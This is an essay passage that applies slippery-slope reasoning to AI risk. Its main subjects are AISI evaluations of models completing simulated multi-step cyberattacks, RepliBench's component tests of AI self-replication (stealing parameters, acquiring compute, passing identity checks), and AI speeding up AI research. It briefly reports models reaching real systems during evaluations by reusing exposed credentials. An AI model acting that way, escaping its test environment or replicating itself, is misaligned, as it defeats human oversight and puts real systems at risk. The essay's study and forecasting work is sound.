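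A developer might also supply the practice by accident. Companies want agents that can search a database, use the result to update a calendar and then send the right message, and an agent that learns to pass results along might do the same with passwords. It is uncertain how far such learning carries over. Sun and colleagues prepared a model for their invented puzzles with two other families of about equal difficulty. The model achieved near-complete success after practice on the family that also involved spotting patterns, but not after practice on the one that involved comparing numbers. Office work shares some of the structure of data theft, but these results don't show whether the two are similar enough for the learning to carry over.

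The component skills still matter, because a model that lacks one usually can't learn the combined ability. That gives developers a reason to keep a rare and difficult component, such as specialist knowledge about a pathogen, out of a model. Leaving a component out works less well if an agent can look it up or its user can provide it.

Arguments about regulation have the same structure. A register of AI models, a duty to report incidents and a staff of inspectors are all components of a licensing system, but they don't amount to one if companies can still release a model without permission. A legislature that already has these components needs only one more law to require permission, and opponents of licensing can reasonably say that the components make that law easier to pass and enforce. They would still have to show that the legislature is likely to want it.

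### Larger models and agents

Most of these experiments used models with one to seven billion parameters and tasks invented by the researchers. Artificial tasks let researchers know that a combination is new to the model, which is nearly impossible with ordinary tasks if the model was trained on much of the internet. But they also leave out most of what makes real work difficult, such as deciding what the task is.

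Xu and colleagues used standard mathematics problems, which are closer to ordinary work. One small model solved 81.5% of single problems on every attempt, but only 41.4% of joined pairs. If joining added no difficulty and the problems in each pair were typical, it should have solved about 66% of the pairs, so combining the problems was hard in itself. Training on pairs then helped larger models with ordinary competition problems. With the same number of training problems, a model with 14 billion parameters scored 43.3% on a 2024 competition after training on pairs and 34.4% after training on single problems. Averaged over four mathematics tests, the difference was smaller, at 30.4% compared with 25.7%. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the difference on the competition was much larger, at 47.7% compared with 25.2%, but its score after training on single problems was lower than the smaller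 model's, so that comparison probably exaggerates the benefit.

Park and colleagues looked for their pattern in a 32-billion-parameter system that writes mathematical proofs. Among proofs that split into two parts, the second part contained most of the work in 35% of the training examples, but in only 29% of the proofs the system wrote after reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that such structures are harder to learn, but the researchers had no copy of the system from before reinforcement learning to compare, and writing fewer proofs of this kind doesn't show that the system is worse at them.

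The evidence for frontier agents is indirect. METR's long software tasks can't easily be split up, so a model that completes them must be combining skills. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face also combined several steps in a real intrusion. We can't tell from either case whether the models had already practised similar combinations in training. A developer could find out by withholding chosen combinations from an agent's training and then testing the agent on them, as Kong and colleagues did with strings of text. Outsiders can't run this test because they don't know what the agent has practised.

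## What tests of parts miss about the whole

Another way to test whether a model can combine its skills is to give it the whole job. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, does this with simulated cyberattacks, and it also tests many of the same skills separately. Comparing the two sets of results can show how well the separate tests predicted performance on the full attacks.

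In a capture-the-flag task, which tests a single skill, the model gets one system with a weakness and has to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network of computers where the model has to work out a long series of steps and complete them in order without help.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a clear gap between doing parts of a task and doing the whole. In cybersecurity, models had begun to solve single challenges that normally require a person with ten years' experience, but they still struggled with attacks in several stages. In biology, models could find the DNA sequences for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, but had trouble joining them in the right order.

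### A 32-step attack

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that ends with full control of it. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text it reads and writes) increased performance by up to 59%. The person running the model needed no special skill to raise the budget.

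The first complete attacks came in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview.

| Model | Budget in tokens | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 steps on average |
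| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 steps on average, no complete attack |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 steps on average, 3 complete attacks in 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (May 2026) | 100 million | 3 complete attacks in 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint (May 2026) | 100 million | 6 complete attacks in 10 |

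The network was an easy target. The models started with access to it, nobody was defending it, and they lost nothing by setting off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it had already got into.

### Whether partial progress predicted completion

An observer in February 2026 might have extended the trend in the averages at 10 million tokens, which had risen by 8.1 steps in eighteen months. At that rate, the average would have reached 32 steps in early 2030. If it had instead kept growing by the same proportion, doubling about every seven months, it would have reached 32 steps in early 2027. Both forecasts were too slow, since the first complete attack was only two months away.

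One reason is that the April tests used ten times as many tokens. Another is that a model can complete some attacks long before its average reaches 32 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, but it completed all 32 steps in three of them and averaged about 18 in the other seven.

The best single attempt in the earlier comparison was a better guide than the average. It had reached 22 steps, which became the average for Mythos Preview. But those 22 steps represented about 6 of the 14 hours that an expert would need for the whole attack, so more than half the work still lay in the last ten steps. (AISI later raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours.) Counting hours instead of steps was sensible, but it made the forecast worse, and an observer who did so might have been falsely reassured.

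The formula for long tasks would have given more warning. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model that averaged 16 steps would be about 95% accurate on each step and would complete the attack in about 22% of attempts. Opus 4.6 completed the attack in none of its ten attempts. Under those assumptions, that would happen about 9% of the time, so the model may have been unlucky, or a few steps may have been much harder than the rest. Either way, its average of 16 steps was a reason to expect complete attacks fairly soon, although nobody had yet seen one.

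AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, shows how a few hard steps can keep a model from completing a whole task. It simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, and up to February no model had completed more than three steps. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but AISI noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary computing parts of the range, so the failure didn't necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. In May the newer checkpoint completed the range in three of ten attempts. When a model gets stuck early, a test of the whole task provides no evidence about the later steps. The obvious remedy is to test those steps separately.

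By May, the single-skill tests had become too easy to measure much further improvement. Six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and the sixth every time without that limit. But it failed to complete The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts. A model could score almost perfectly on tests of individual skills and still fail most of the time at a task that combined them.

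In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested models on a different set of ranges, concluded that the models "remain far from reliable end-to-end attackers". It mentioned trouble with long chains of steps and large differences between attempts at the same task. This was a fair description of models that completed some attacks and not others, but a poor basis for predicting how long they would remain unreliable, because a small improvement on each step can make a model finish much more often.

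### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, the hardest of these ranges, in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't plant a way in. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which are meant to stop them from helping with attacks, so the results don't reflect what the public versions would do.

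*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11 finished runs. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A model with a true success rate of about 76% would succeed 11 times in a row one time in twenty, so a record like GPT-6 Astra's doesn't prove that a model never fails. But the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to explain by luck.

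AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models solved it the first time AISI tested them and that AISI had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra could look small or large beforehand, depending on which tests an observer had seen. In September the security company Irregular published *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which compares the two models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on single challenges rose from 94% to 100% in simulating network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting software flaws. Someone who saw only these figures could have called GPT-6 Astra a modest improvement on a model that was already good.

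Short challenges can't easily distinguish between error rates that are close together but have very different effects over a long task. A model that gets 94% of steps right finishes 32 in a row about 14% of the time, while one that gets 99% right does so 72% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right does so about 97% of the time. These percentages are only an illustration, because the challenges aren't the same as steps on a range.

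Tests of longer work gave a clearer signal. Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra solved a scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before, and described the overall increase in capability as sharp. OpenAI had already placed GPT-5.6 Sol at the "High" level of its cybersecurity scale, and in August it had said that it couldn't rule out the next level, "Critical", for Astra. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. This criterion describes a whole task, and AISI's December results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet it.

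However, Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra didn't succeed against fully hardened targets, which could have made its later success on Zero Energy seem less likely. And a change in results from none to all doesn't measure how much the model's underlying ability grew, because a pass-or-fail test gives the same score to a model that gets stuck at the last step as to one that gets stuck at the first.

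The models also did things on this range that a list of separate skills might have left out. According to Constantin, they formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, none of which AISI had seen on its earlier ranges. A model could succeed on those ranges by finding a planted weakness, but this one had none, so a model had to do something closer to research.

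### Testing the parts of self-replication

For some dangers, a realistic test of the whole would itself be dangerous. One is self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself to new computers and keeps running there. AISI's RepliBench instead tests the parts, with 20 evaluations in four areas: obtaining a model's parameters, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto the new computers, and keeping it running there. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud company and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

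On 11 of these evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. They did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves and keeping their access.

AISI concludes only that models are acquiring some of the abilities they would need, and that the models it tested were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tasks are simplified, and a real attempt would require several actions in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI adds that passing the tests doesn't guarantee that a model could do the same things outside them.

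The same average over the parts can also correspond to very different chances of completing the whole. Suppose a model has to succeed in all four areas, and its chances in each are independent. If it has a 60% chance in every area, it completes the whole 13% of the time. If it has a 95% chance in two areas and 25% in the other two, the average is still 60%, but it completes the whole less than 6% of the time. If its chances are 100%, 100%, 40% and 0%, which also average 60%, it never does. The lowest scores are therefore more useful than the average, and AISI was right to publish results for the separate areas.

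A low score on one part of a task is reassuring only if the model needs that part. A model doesn't have to steal its parameters if its developer has published them, and a human accomplice could pass an identity check for it. In Zero Energy, for example, a mistake in how AISI set up the network gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended and let them skip a stage. A developer who argues that its model can't complete an attack because it fails at the third stage is assuming that there is no way around that stage.

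Passing most of RepliBench and failing the rest therefore doesn't show whether a model can replicate. A critic can reasonably use a high score to argue that fewer obstacles remain, particularly since training on combined tasks can sometimes teach a model to join skills it already has. The 2025 scores are also too old to be reassuring about current models. The same report found that models struggled with multi-stage cyberattacks, but a year later they were completing them. The scores also don't measure whether models are inclined to replicate, and AISI had found no evidence of models trying to do so spontaneously.

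### From a simulated network to a real one

Solving a cyber range harms nobody, and a real attack could fail for reasons that the range leaves out. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists many of AISI's caveats about its Zero Energy range. The range had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. AISI had turned off some standard Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. The models only had to gain administrative control of one part of the network.

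The missing security team may be the most important of these. On Irregular's single challenges in evasion, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Evasion matters most when somebody is watching, so Zero Energy only lightly tested this skill, which had barely improved. The test of the part therefore adds something that the test of the whole left out. It suggests that a well-monitored network could still be a serious obstacle for GPT-6 Astra, although no one can calculate from the 52% how often such a network would stop it.

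Other differences could make real networks easier to attack. Zero Energy was small. It had no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that most organisations have, and both tend to create weaknesses. AISI also noted that better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the results.

Some evidence suggests that the ability to combine steps carries over to real systems. In July, AISI reported that a model had found a way for an ordinary user of a real system to reach other people's data. The method combined five independent steps, and the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The search cost less than £150 in tokens. In this case the people responsible for the system learned of the problem, but an attacker could search for one in the same way. Tests have also not always been isolated from the real world. Martin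 (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the public evidence on the Mythos models in June, describes one argument from sceptics: the launch of GPT-5.5, which did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, didn't lead to a catastrophe. This is good evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but weaker evidence about the Astra models, which solved a much harder range. Smaller attacks could also have increased without a catastrophe.

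Such a rise seems to have begun this autumn. In September, Martin reported that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable increase in attacks. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and their tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, largely because attackers could combine widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. This harm comes mainly from the number of attacks and doesn't require a model that can solve Zero Energy, so holding back only the strongest models would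 do little to reduce it.

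## What makes one step lead to the next

A slippery slope argument also needs a driver, a reason why the people who take the first step, or others after them, will take the next. Even a perfect test of one model can't show whether anyone will build a stronger one.

Volokh (2003) argues in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* that one step can lead to the next because different people may make the later decision. This answers the usual objection to slippery slope arguments, that people can take the harmless step now and refuse the harmful one later. Someone who supports decision A and opposes decision B may see a clear line between them, but the risk of B depends on how likely other citizens, judges and legislators are to draw the line there. Volokh therefore counts as a slippery slope any case in which A, which you might like, makes it materially more likely that others will bring about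 B, which you oppose.

This definition doesn't require a gray zone, a long series of steps or even a resemblance between A and B. The others can be a small minority if they have the swing vote. The definition also covers a race between AI companies, which van der Burg's would exclude. A safety team may know exactly which model it would refuse to release, but a new chief executive or a rival could end up making that decision.

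### From gun registration to confiscation

Volokh's main example is the fear that gun registration will lead to confiscation. It could do so in several ways, each of which depends on different facts.

Gun registration could lead to confiscation by making it easier, even if nobody changes their mind about whether confiscation is right. If the police don't know who owns guns, they have to search every home, which is expensive and would infuriate people who own none. With a register, they can search only the homes of owners who fail to hand their guns in. Registration might also remove a legal obstacle. The US Constitution forbids a general search of all homes, but a judge might accept an entry in the register as grounds for searching a particular home.

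Volokh's second example shows how lower costs can change a vote. Suppose 20% of voters want no police cameras on street lamps, 20% want cameras only if the police soon erase the recordings and don't use face recognition, and 60% want cameras with permanent recordings and face recognition. Suppose also that 30% of each of the last two groups object to the price. The full system gets 42% of the vote and fails, while the limited system gets 56% and passes. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the price is no longer an objection, and the full system passes with 60%. The limited system couldn't have passed without the 14% of voters who wanted only limited cameras and accepted the price, and it led to the outcome they liked least.

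A law that people ignore can have a similar effect. Some voters may oppose a ban on marijuana but dislike unenforced laws even more, so they vote against the ban but support harsh enforcement if it passes and people ignore it. The same could happen with an AI law if companies ignored a duty to report incidents and voters who had never wanted the duty then supported inspections.

Registration could also change attitudes. Many people treat the law as evidence of what is right or true. Someone who knows nothing about the drug peyote may reasonably infer from Congress's ban that it is dangerous. Similarly, gun registration might lead people to see owning a gun as a privilege that the government grants. Volokh conjectures that this effect is strongest on complicated subjects about which few voters have firm views. AI regulation fits that description well.

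A third possibility is that people tolerate each change because it is small. Few people own .50-calibre rifles, so most voters would ignore a ban on them or defer to institutions they trust. Journalists are also less likely to cover the seventh step in a series than the first. This favours only those small changes that influential institutions or a committed minority support.

Gun registration could also shift political power. If it is enough of a nuisance, fewer people will buy guns, and fewer voters will have a personal reason to oppose confiscation. An AI law with high fixed costs could similarly weaken opposition to licensing by driving out the small developers who would fight it hardest. But a successful model can shift power toward opponents of regulation, because it brings its developer more money for lobbying.

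Finally, a victory can create momentum by making a movement look strong to legislators, donors and activists. A compromise that gives each side something reduces this risk, because neither side clearly wins.

In the case of guns, Volokh considers only the effects on financial and legal costs fairly plausible. He notes that confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, but admits that nobody can be sure registration helped cause it. A critic who lists five mechanisms without evidence for any of them makes the reverse multiple-stage error. In the full version of the article, Volokh points out that refusing A can itself lead to B, if voters react against what they see as obstinacy. That would raise *p*₀, the chance of the end state if the agent refuses the first step.

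### Reasons that carry over

In law and politics, people usually have to justify what they do. Rizzo and Whitman argue in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* that slippery slopes in these fields therefore work through arguments. Accepting one argument makes people more likely to accept another, which then justifies a further act.

One example is public healthcare. Once taxpayers pay for everyone's treatment, one person's risky habits cost other people money, so the argument that the state should restrict unhealthy food to save money becomes more persuasive, even though nobody's values have changed. California provides some evidence that legislators accept such arguments. One reason for its 1992 rule that all motorcyclists must wear helmets was that taxpayers were bearing most of the cost of accidents.

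Separate majorities can also accept two proposals that almost nobody wants together. Rizzo and Whitman imagine that 49% of voters want generous welfare but would rather keep the present system than combine generous welfare with tighter immigration. Another 49% prefer the present system but would want tighter immigration if welfare became generous. The remaining 2% want both. The first group and the 2% pass generous welfare with 51%. The second group and the 2% then pass tighter immigration with 51%. Yet 98% of voters prefer the present system to the combination. A critic would need to know how voters rank the combinations to tell whether this could really happen, and separate polls on welfare and immigration wouldn't show that.

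In court, precedent can have a similar effect. *The Deliberative Ethics of the Slippery Slope* (Lister, 2006) describes two judges, Anna and Bob. Anna accepts a first change on a principle that she thinks doesn't justify any further change. Bob thinks the principle is mistaken, but he respects her decision as precedent and reads the principle as requiring a second change. He therefore approves the second change, although neither judge thinks it is the best outcome.

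Some reasons for releasing an AI model carry over to the next model much more easily than others. A developer that points to rivals already selling something equally capable can give the same reason for its next model as soon as a rival catches up, however dangerous both models have become. But if the developer's reason is that the model failed to break into a protected network in tests, it has to test the next model before using that reason again.

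### Evidence for and against each driver

The table lists evidence that would support or count against each driver.

| Driver | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | People who opposed B because of its cost support it after A | B costs as much as before, or its opponents had other reasons |
| Changed attitudes | Support for B rises more where A passed than in similar places | Support rises equally everywhere, or rose before A |
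| Tolerance of small changes | People accept in instalments what they reject as a single proposal | Opposition grows with each instalment |
| Political power | The opponents of B lose members or money because of A | The balance between the two sides stays the same |
| Momentum | B gains backers after A narrowly passes, but not after A narrowly fails | B does equally well either way |
| Reasons that carry over | Decision-makers rely on the case for A when they approve B | They give other reasons, or would have approved B anyway |

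The last kind of evidence is often the easiest to find, because courts publish their reasons. In 1965 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on married couples using contraceptives, and three justices denied that the decision had wider implications. The court relied on the decision in 1972 to extend the right to unmarried people, and cited it again in 2003 when striking down laws against gay sex. Lister acknowledges that the same change in society could have led to all these decisions, but he thinks the citations make it plausible that a different decision in 1965 would have delayed the later ones. Citations are weaker evidence when judges would have reached the same result anyway and were only looking for support.

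### Euthanasia in the Netherlands

Opponents of voluntary euthanasia, in which a doctor ends a patient's life at the patient's request, warned that doctors who were allowed to do this would also start ending the lives of patients who hadn't asked. This has been one of the easiest slippery slope predictions to check.

Dutch courts began to tolerate euthanasia under certain conditions in the 1970s and 1980s, and a law permitting it took effect in 2002. Since 1990, researchers have regularly drawn a sample of death certificates and sent the doctors an anonymous questionnaire to find out whether they gave a drug to hasten death and whether the patient had explicitly requested this. In 2017, Agnes van der Heide and colleagues published 25 years of results in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

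| Year | Euthanasia on request, % of all deaths | Ending of life without an explicit request, % of all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 1995 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| 2001 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| 2005 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 2010 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| 2015 | 4.5 | 0.3 |

The share of deaths in which doctors ended a patient's life without a request fell from 0.8% in 1990 to less than half that in later surveys, while euthanasia on request more than doubled. If legalization made doctors more willing to act without a request, some other influence must have more than cancelled the effect. Opponents such as the legal scholar John Keown saw the 1990 figure, about a thousand deaths, as evidence that the slide had already happened, but a single survey can't show a change over time.

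No survey predates the courts' tolerance of euthanasia, which could already have raised the 1990 figure. Belgian data provide a partial check. In Flanders, doctors ended life without an explicit request in 3.2% of deaths in 1998, four years before Belgium legalized euthanasia, and in 1.8% in 2007. So the practice can be common where all euthanasia is illegal, and *p*₀ was probably well above zero in the Netherlands too.

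The other gap concerns classification. Between 2005 and 2015, the share of Dutch patients whom doctors kept deeply sedated until they died rose from about 8% to 18%. Some of these patients might once have received a lethal drug without asking for it, so part of the decline may be only a change of method. Even so, the figures are good evidence against a large increase after the 2002 law.

Other opponents feared that more kinds of patient would become eligible, and to them the Dutch figures look like confirmation. Between 2010 and 2024, the euthanasia cases reported to the Dutch review committees rose from 2 to 219 for psychiatric illness and from 25 to 427 for dementia. Both grew much faster than reports of all kinds, which roughly tripled from 3,136 to 9,958. In 2024 the government also extended euthanasia to some terminally ill children under twelve.

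Most of this growth didn't require a new law. The 2002 law requires unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement, but not a terminal illness, and the Dutch Supreme Court had accepted in 1994 that psychiatric suffering could qualify. Doctors agreed to requests more often. A clinic that opened in 2012 for patients whose own doctors had refused them probably contributed, which would be an example of a step becoming easier to take. Attitudes may also have changed, but we can't separate the two effects using the committees' totals.

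People also disagree about whether this end state is bad. A supporter can accept every figure and reply that patients who were eligible all along can now find a doctor willing to help. A critic should therefore name the feared end state before looking at the data. Otherwise, someone who predicted killing without consent can point to the psychiatric cases and claim to have been right. AI critics make the same mistake if they predict a loss of human control and then count every increase in capability as confirmation.

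### AI that helps to build AI

Among the drivers of AI development, the use of AI in AI research most resembles Volokh's cameras, because each model can make the next one cheaper and quicker to build.

The best evidence about the size of this effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

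Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version of an index combining many test scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that it tunes its models less closely to the tests than its rivals do.

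A faster pace alone doesn't show that AI caused it. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old pace, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would still be about 1.2 times the old one. With the lower estimate of 1.4, AI would account for only 0.32 of the extra 0.4.

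Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that this included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. So although the doubling has fairly good public support, the claim about its cause rests mainly on METR's judgement. By Mowshowitz's account, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so it was at least not looking to confirm what it already believed.

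Other evidence points in the same direction, but it is hard to convert into a speed. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. Some of his colleagues disagree.

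In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more research work the doubling of overall progress requires. Training compute and better methods both contribute to capability. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Discovering better methods requires both researchers' work and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output is proportional to the square root of their product, so doubling it with the same compute takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She calls this very uncertain, though it is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally reported.

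That is much more than most people report. In a May survey by METR (2026), participants estimated that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, and METR suspected that even this was too high. Anthropic's researchers have newer models and may gain far more from them. If they don't, either Cotra's model is wrong or AI is responsible for less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

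This driver depends on a developer using a model internally, whether or not it releases the model. If a critic persuades Anthropic not to release Model 2 to the public, but its own researchers still use it, the driver remains almost as strong. Arguments against release and against internal use therefore need separate evidence.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

AI could make research twice as fast and leave it at that speed, or each gain in speed could produce another. Suppose that one gain in capability speeds up research enough to produce a second gain *r* times as large, and so on. If *r* is 0.5, the total is

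1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2

so the loop doubles the original gain and dies out. If *r* is more than 1, each gain is larger than the one before.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three stages. Better models do more research work, more research work increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Multiplying the strengths of the stages gives *r*. With purely illustrative strengths of 1.5, 0.8 and 0.7, *r* is 0.84 and the gains add up to about six times the original gain. In another threshold effect, if the second stage strengthens from 0.8 to 1, *r* rises to 1.05 and each gain becomes larger than the last.

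Davidson thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, since a moderate improvement in models led to a large increase in the work they could do. He is less sure about the second, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. The doubling happened without faster growth in compute, which counts against the strong view that the scarcest input sets the pace and extra work should achieve little unless compute grows faster too. It doesn't rule out a shortage of compute later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. For the third stage, he thinks progress has been slightly easier than expected, partly because of reinforcement learning.

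He concludes that the assessment is strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, which he says "could go either way". Even without a self-sustaining loop, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster.

A single measurement can't show whether the loop has levelled off at twice the old speed or is still accelerating, because both can produce the same result at that moment. If METR repeated the assessment in a year and again found a pace about twice the old one, that would suggest the loop had levelled off. A pace four times the old one would suggest that the gains were compounding, provided that the tests could still register improvement.

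The loop also doesn't determine whether the end state is harmful. If AI speeds up work on safety as much as work on capability, the same dangers may arrive sooner without becoming more likely. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that AI's growing ability to build its successors "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

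### Competition between developers

Competition between companies can make one step lead to the next even if AI contributes nothing to research. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". A public statement like this is better evidence of competition than two companies releasing models in the same month, since both might have been waiting for the same chips. But it shows only that a rival led OpenAI to bring forward some releases it was going to make anyway.

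Competition also affects what a company earns from a model it already has. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that competition from open models tends to push the price of AI below its value to users. A developer whose model has cheap near-equivalents has a strong reason to release a better one. Todd adds that more revenue means more money for compute. By his count, which excludes Google's Gemini, frontier AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when he wrote. Sales of one model help pay for the next, so withholding a model from the public does weaken this driver.

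Anthropic's behaviour fits the idea that competition matters. It told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could accelerate other developers. According to Chan and Huamani, Amodei called in September for the whole industry to slow down, while his own company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Fear of falling behind would explain why a company that wants a slower pace doesn't slow down alone, but so would the profits from going faster, and outsiders can't easily tell which is the motive. A clearer test would be whether developers slow down when a leading rival delays a model. If they carry on at the same speed, something other than competition is probably driving them.

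### What slows the series

Some things can keep one step from leading to the next. In Cotra's model, better methods get harder to find as research speeds up, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace. Compute could also become the limit if experiments need more of it than developers can buy. Neither had visibly slowed Anthropic by October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI still needed human help to make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

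Public reaction could also slow the next step. Volokh accepts that a first step can make the next one less likely, and a frightening incident could do that by turning voters or customers against a developer. But if Volokh is right about small steps, people react less to gradual change, and they can't react at all to models they don't know about. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that there had been one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace, because the acceleration is clear only when the internal models are included.

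Official reports may not fill that gap. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, and found that the public version of Anthropic's report understated the acceleration under way.

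## How choices that are reasonable singly can be bad together

A series of steps can end badly even if the person taking them knows exactly what lies ahead, keeps the same preferences throughout and is free to stop at any point.

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagines a woman who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through her body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week she may turn the dial up by one setting and receive $10,000, but she may never turn it down. Each increase is too small for her to feel. At 1,000 she has $10 million and is in such agony that she would give back all the money to return to 0.

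The puzzle needs only three premises:

1. She prefers more money to less and less pain to more, and cares about nothing else.
2. No setting feels any different from the one before it.
3. She would rather be at 0 with nothing than at 1,000 with $10 million.

By the first two premises, she prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000. By the third, she prefers 0 to 1,000, so her preferences form a cycle. Such preferences are irrational under the standard theory of rational choice. The puzzle Quinn raises is that each preference looks sensible, and calling the set irrational doesn't show which one she should give up.

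### Keeping to a plan

Quinn's own answer is that she should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. Suppose she chooses 25. When she gets there she will want to go on to 26, but she knew that when she made the plan, so she has learned nothing that would justify changing it.

The philosopher Michael Bratman defends a similar answer. He argues that if she abandons her plan at 25, she can expect to slide all the way to 1,000 and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, object that a rational person has no reason to expect this. She could stop at 26 with another $10,000 and feel no more pain than at 25, and it is hard to see why that would be irrational.

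The objection works for Quinn's self-torturer, who has all the willpower she needs, but it is weaker for real people and institutions. If a company has twice reached its limit and moved it, Bratman's prediction that it will do so a third time is quite plausible.

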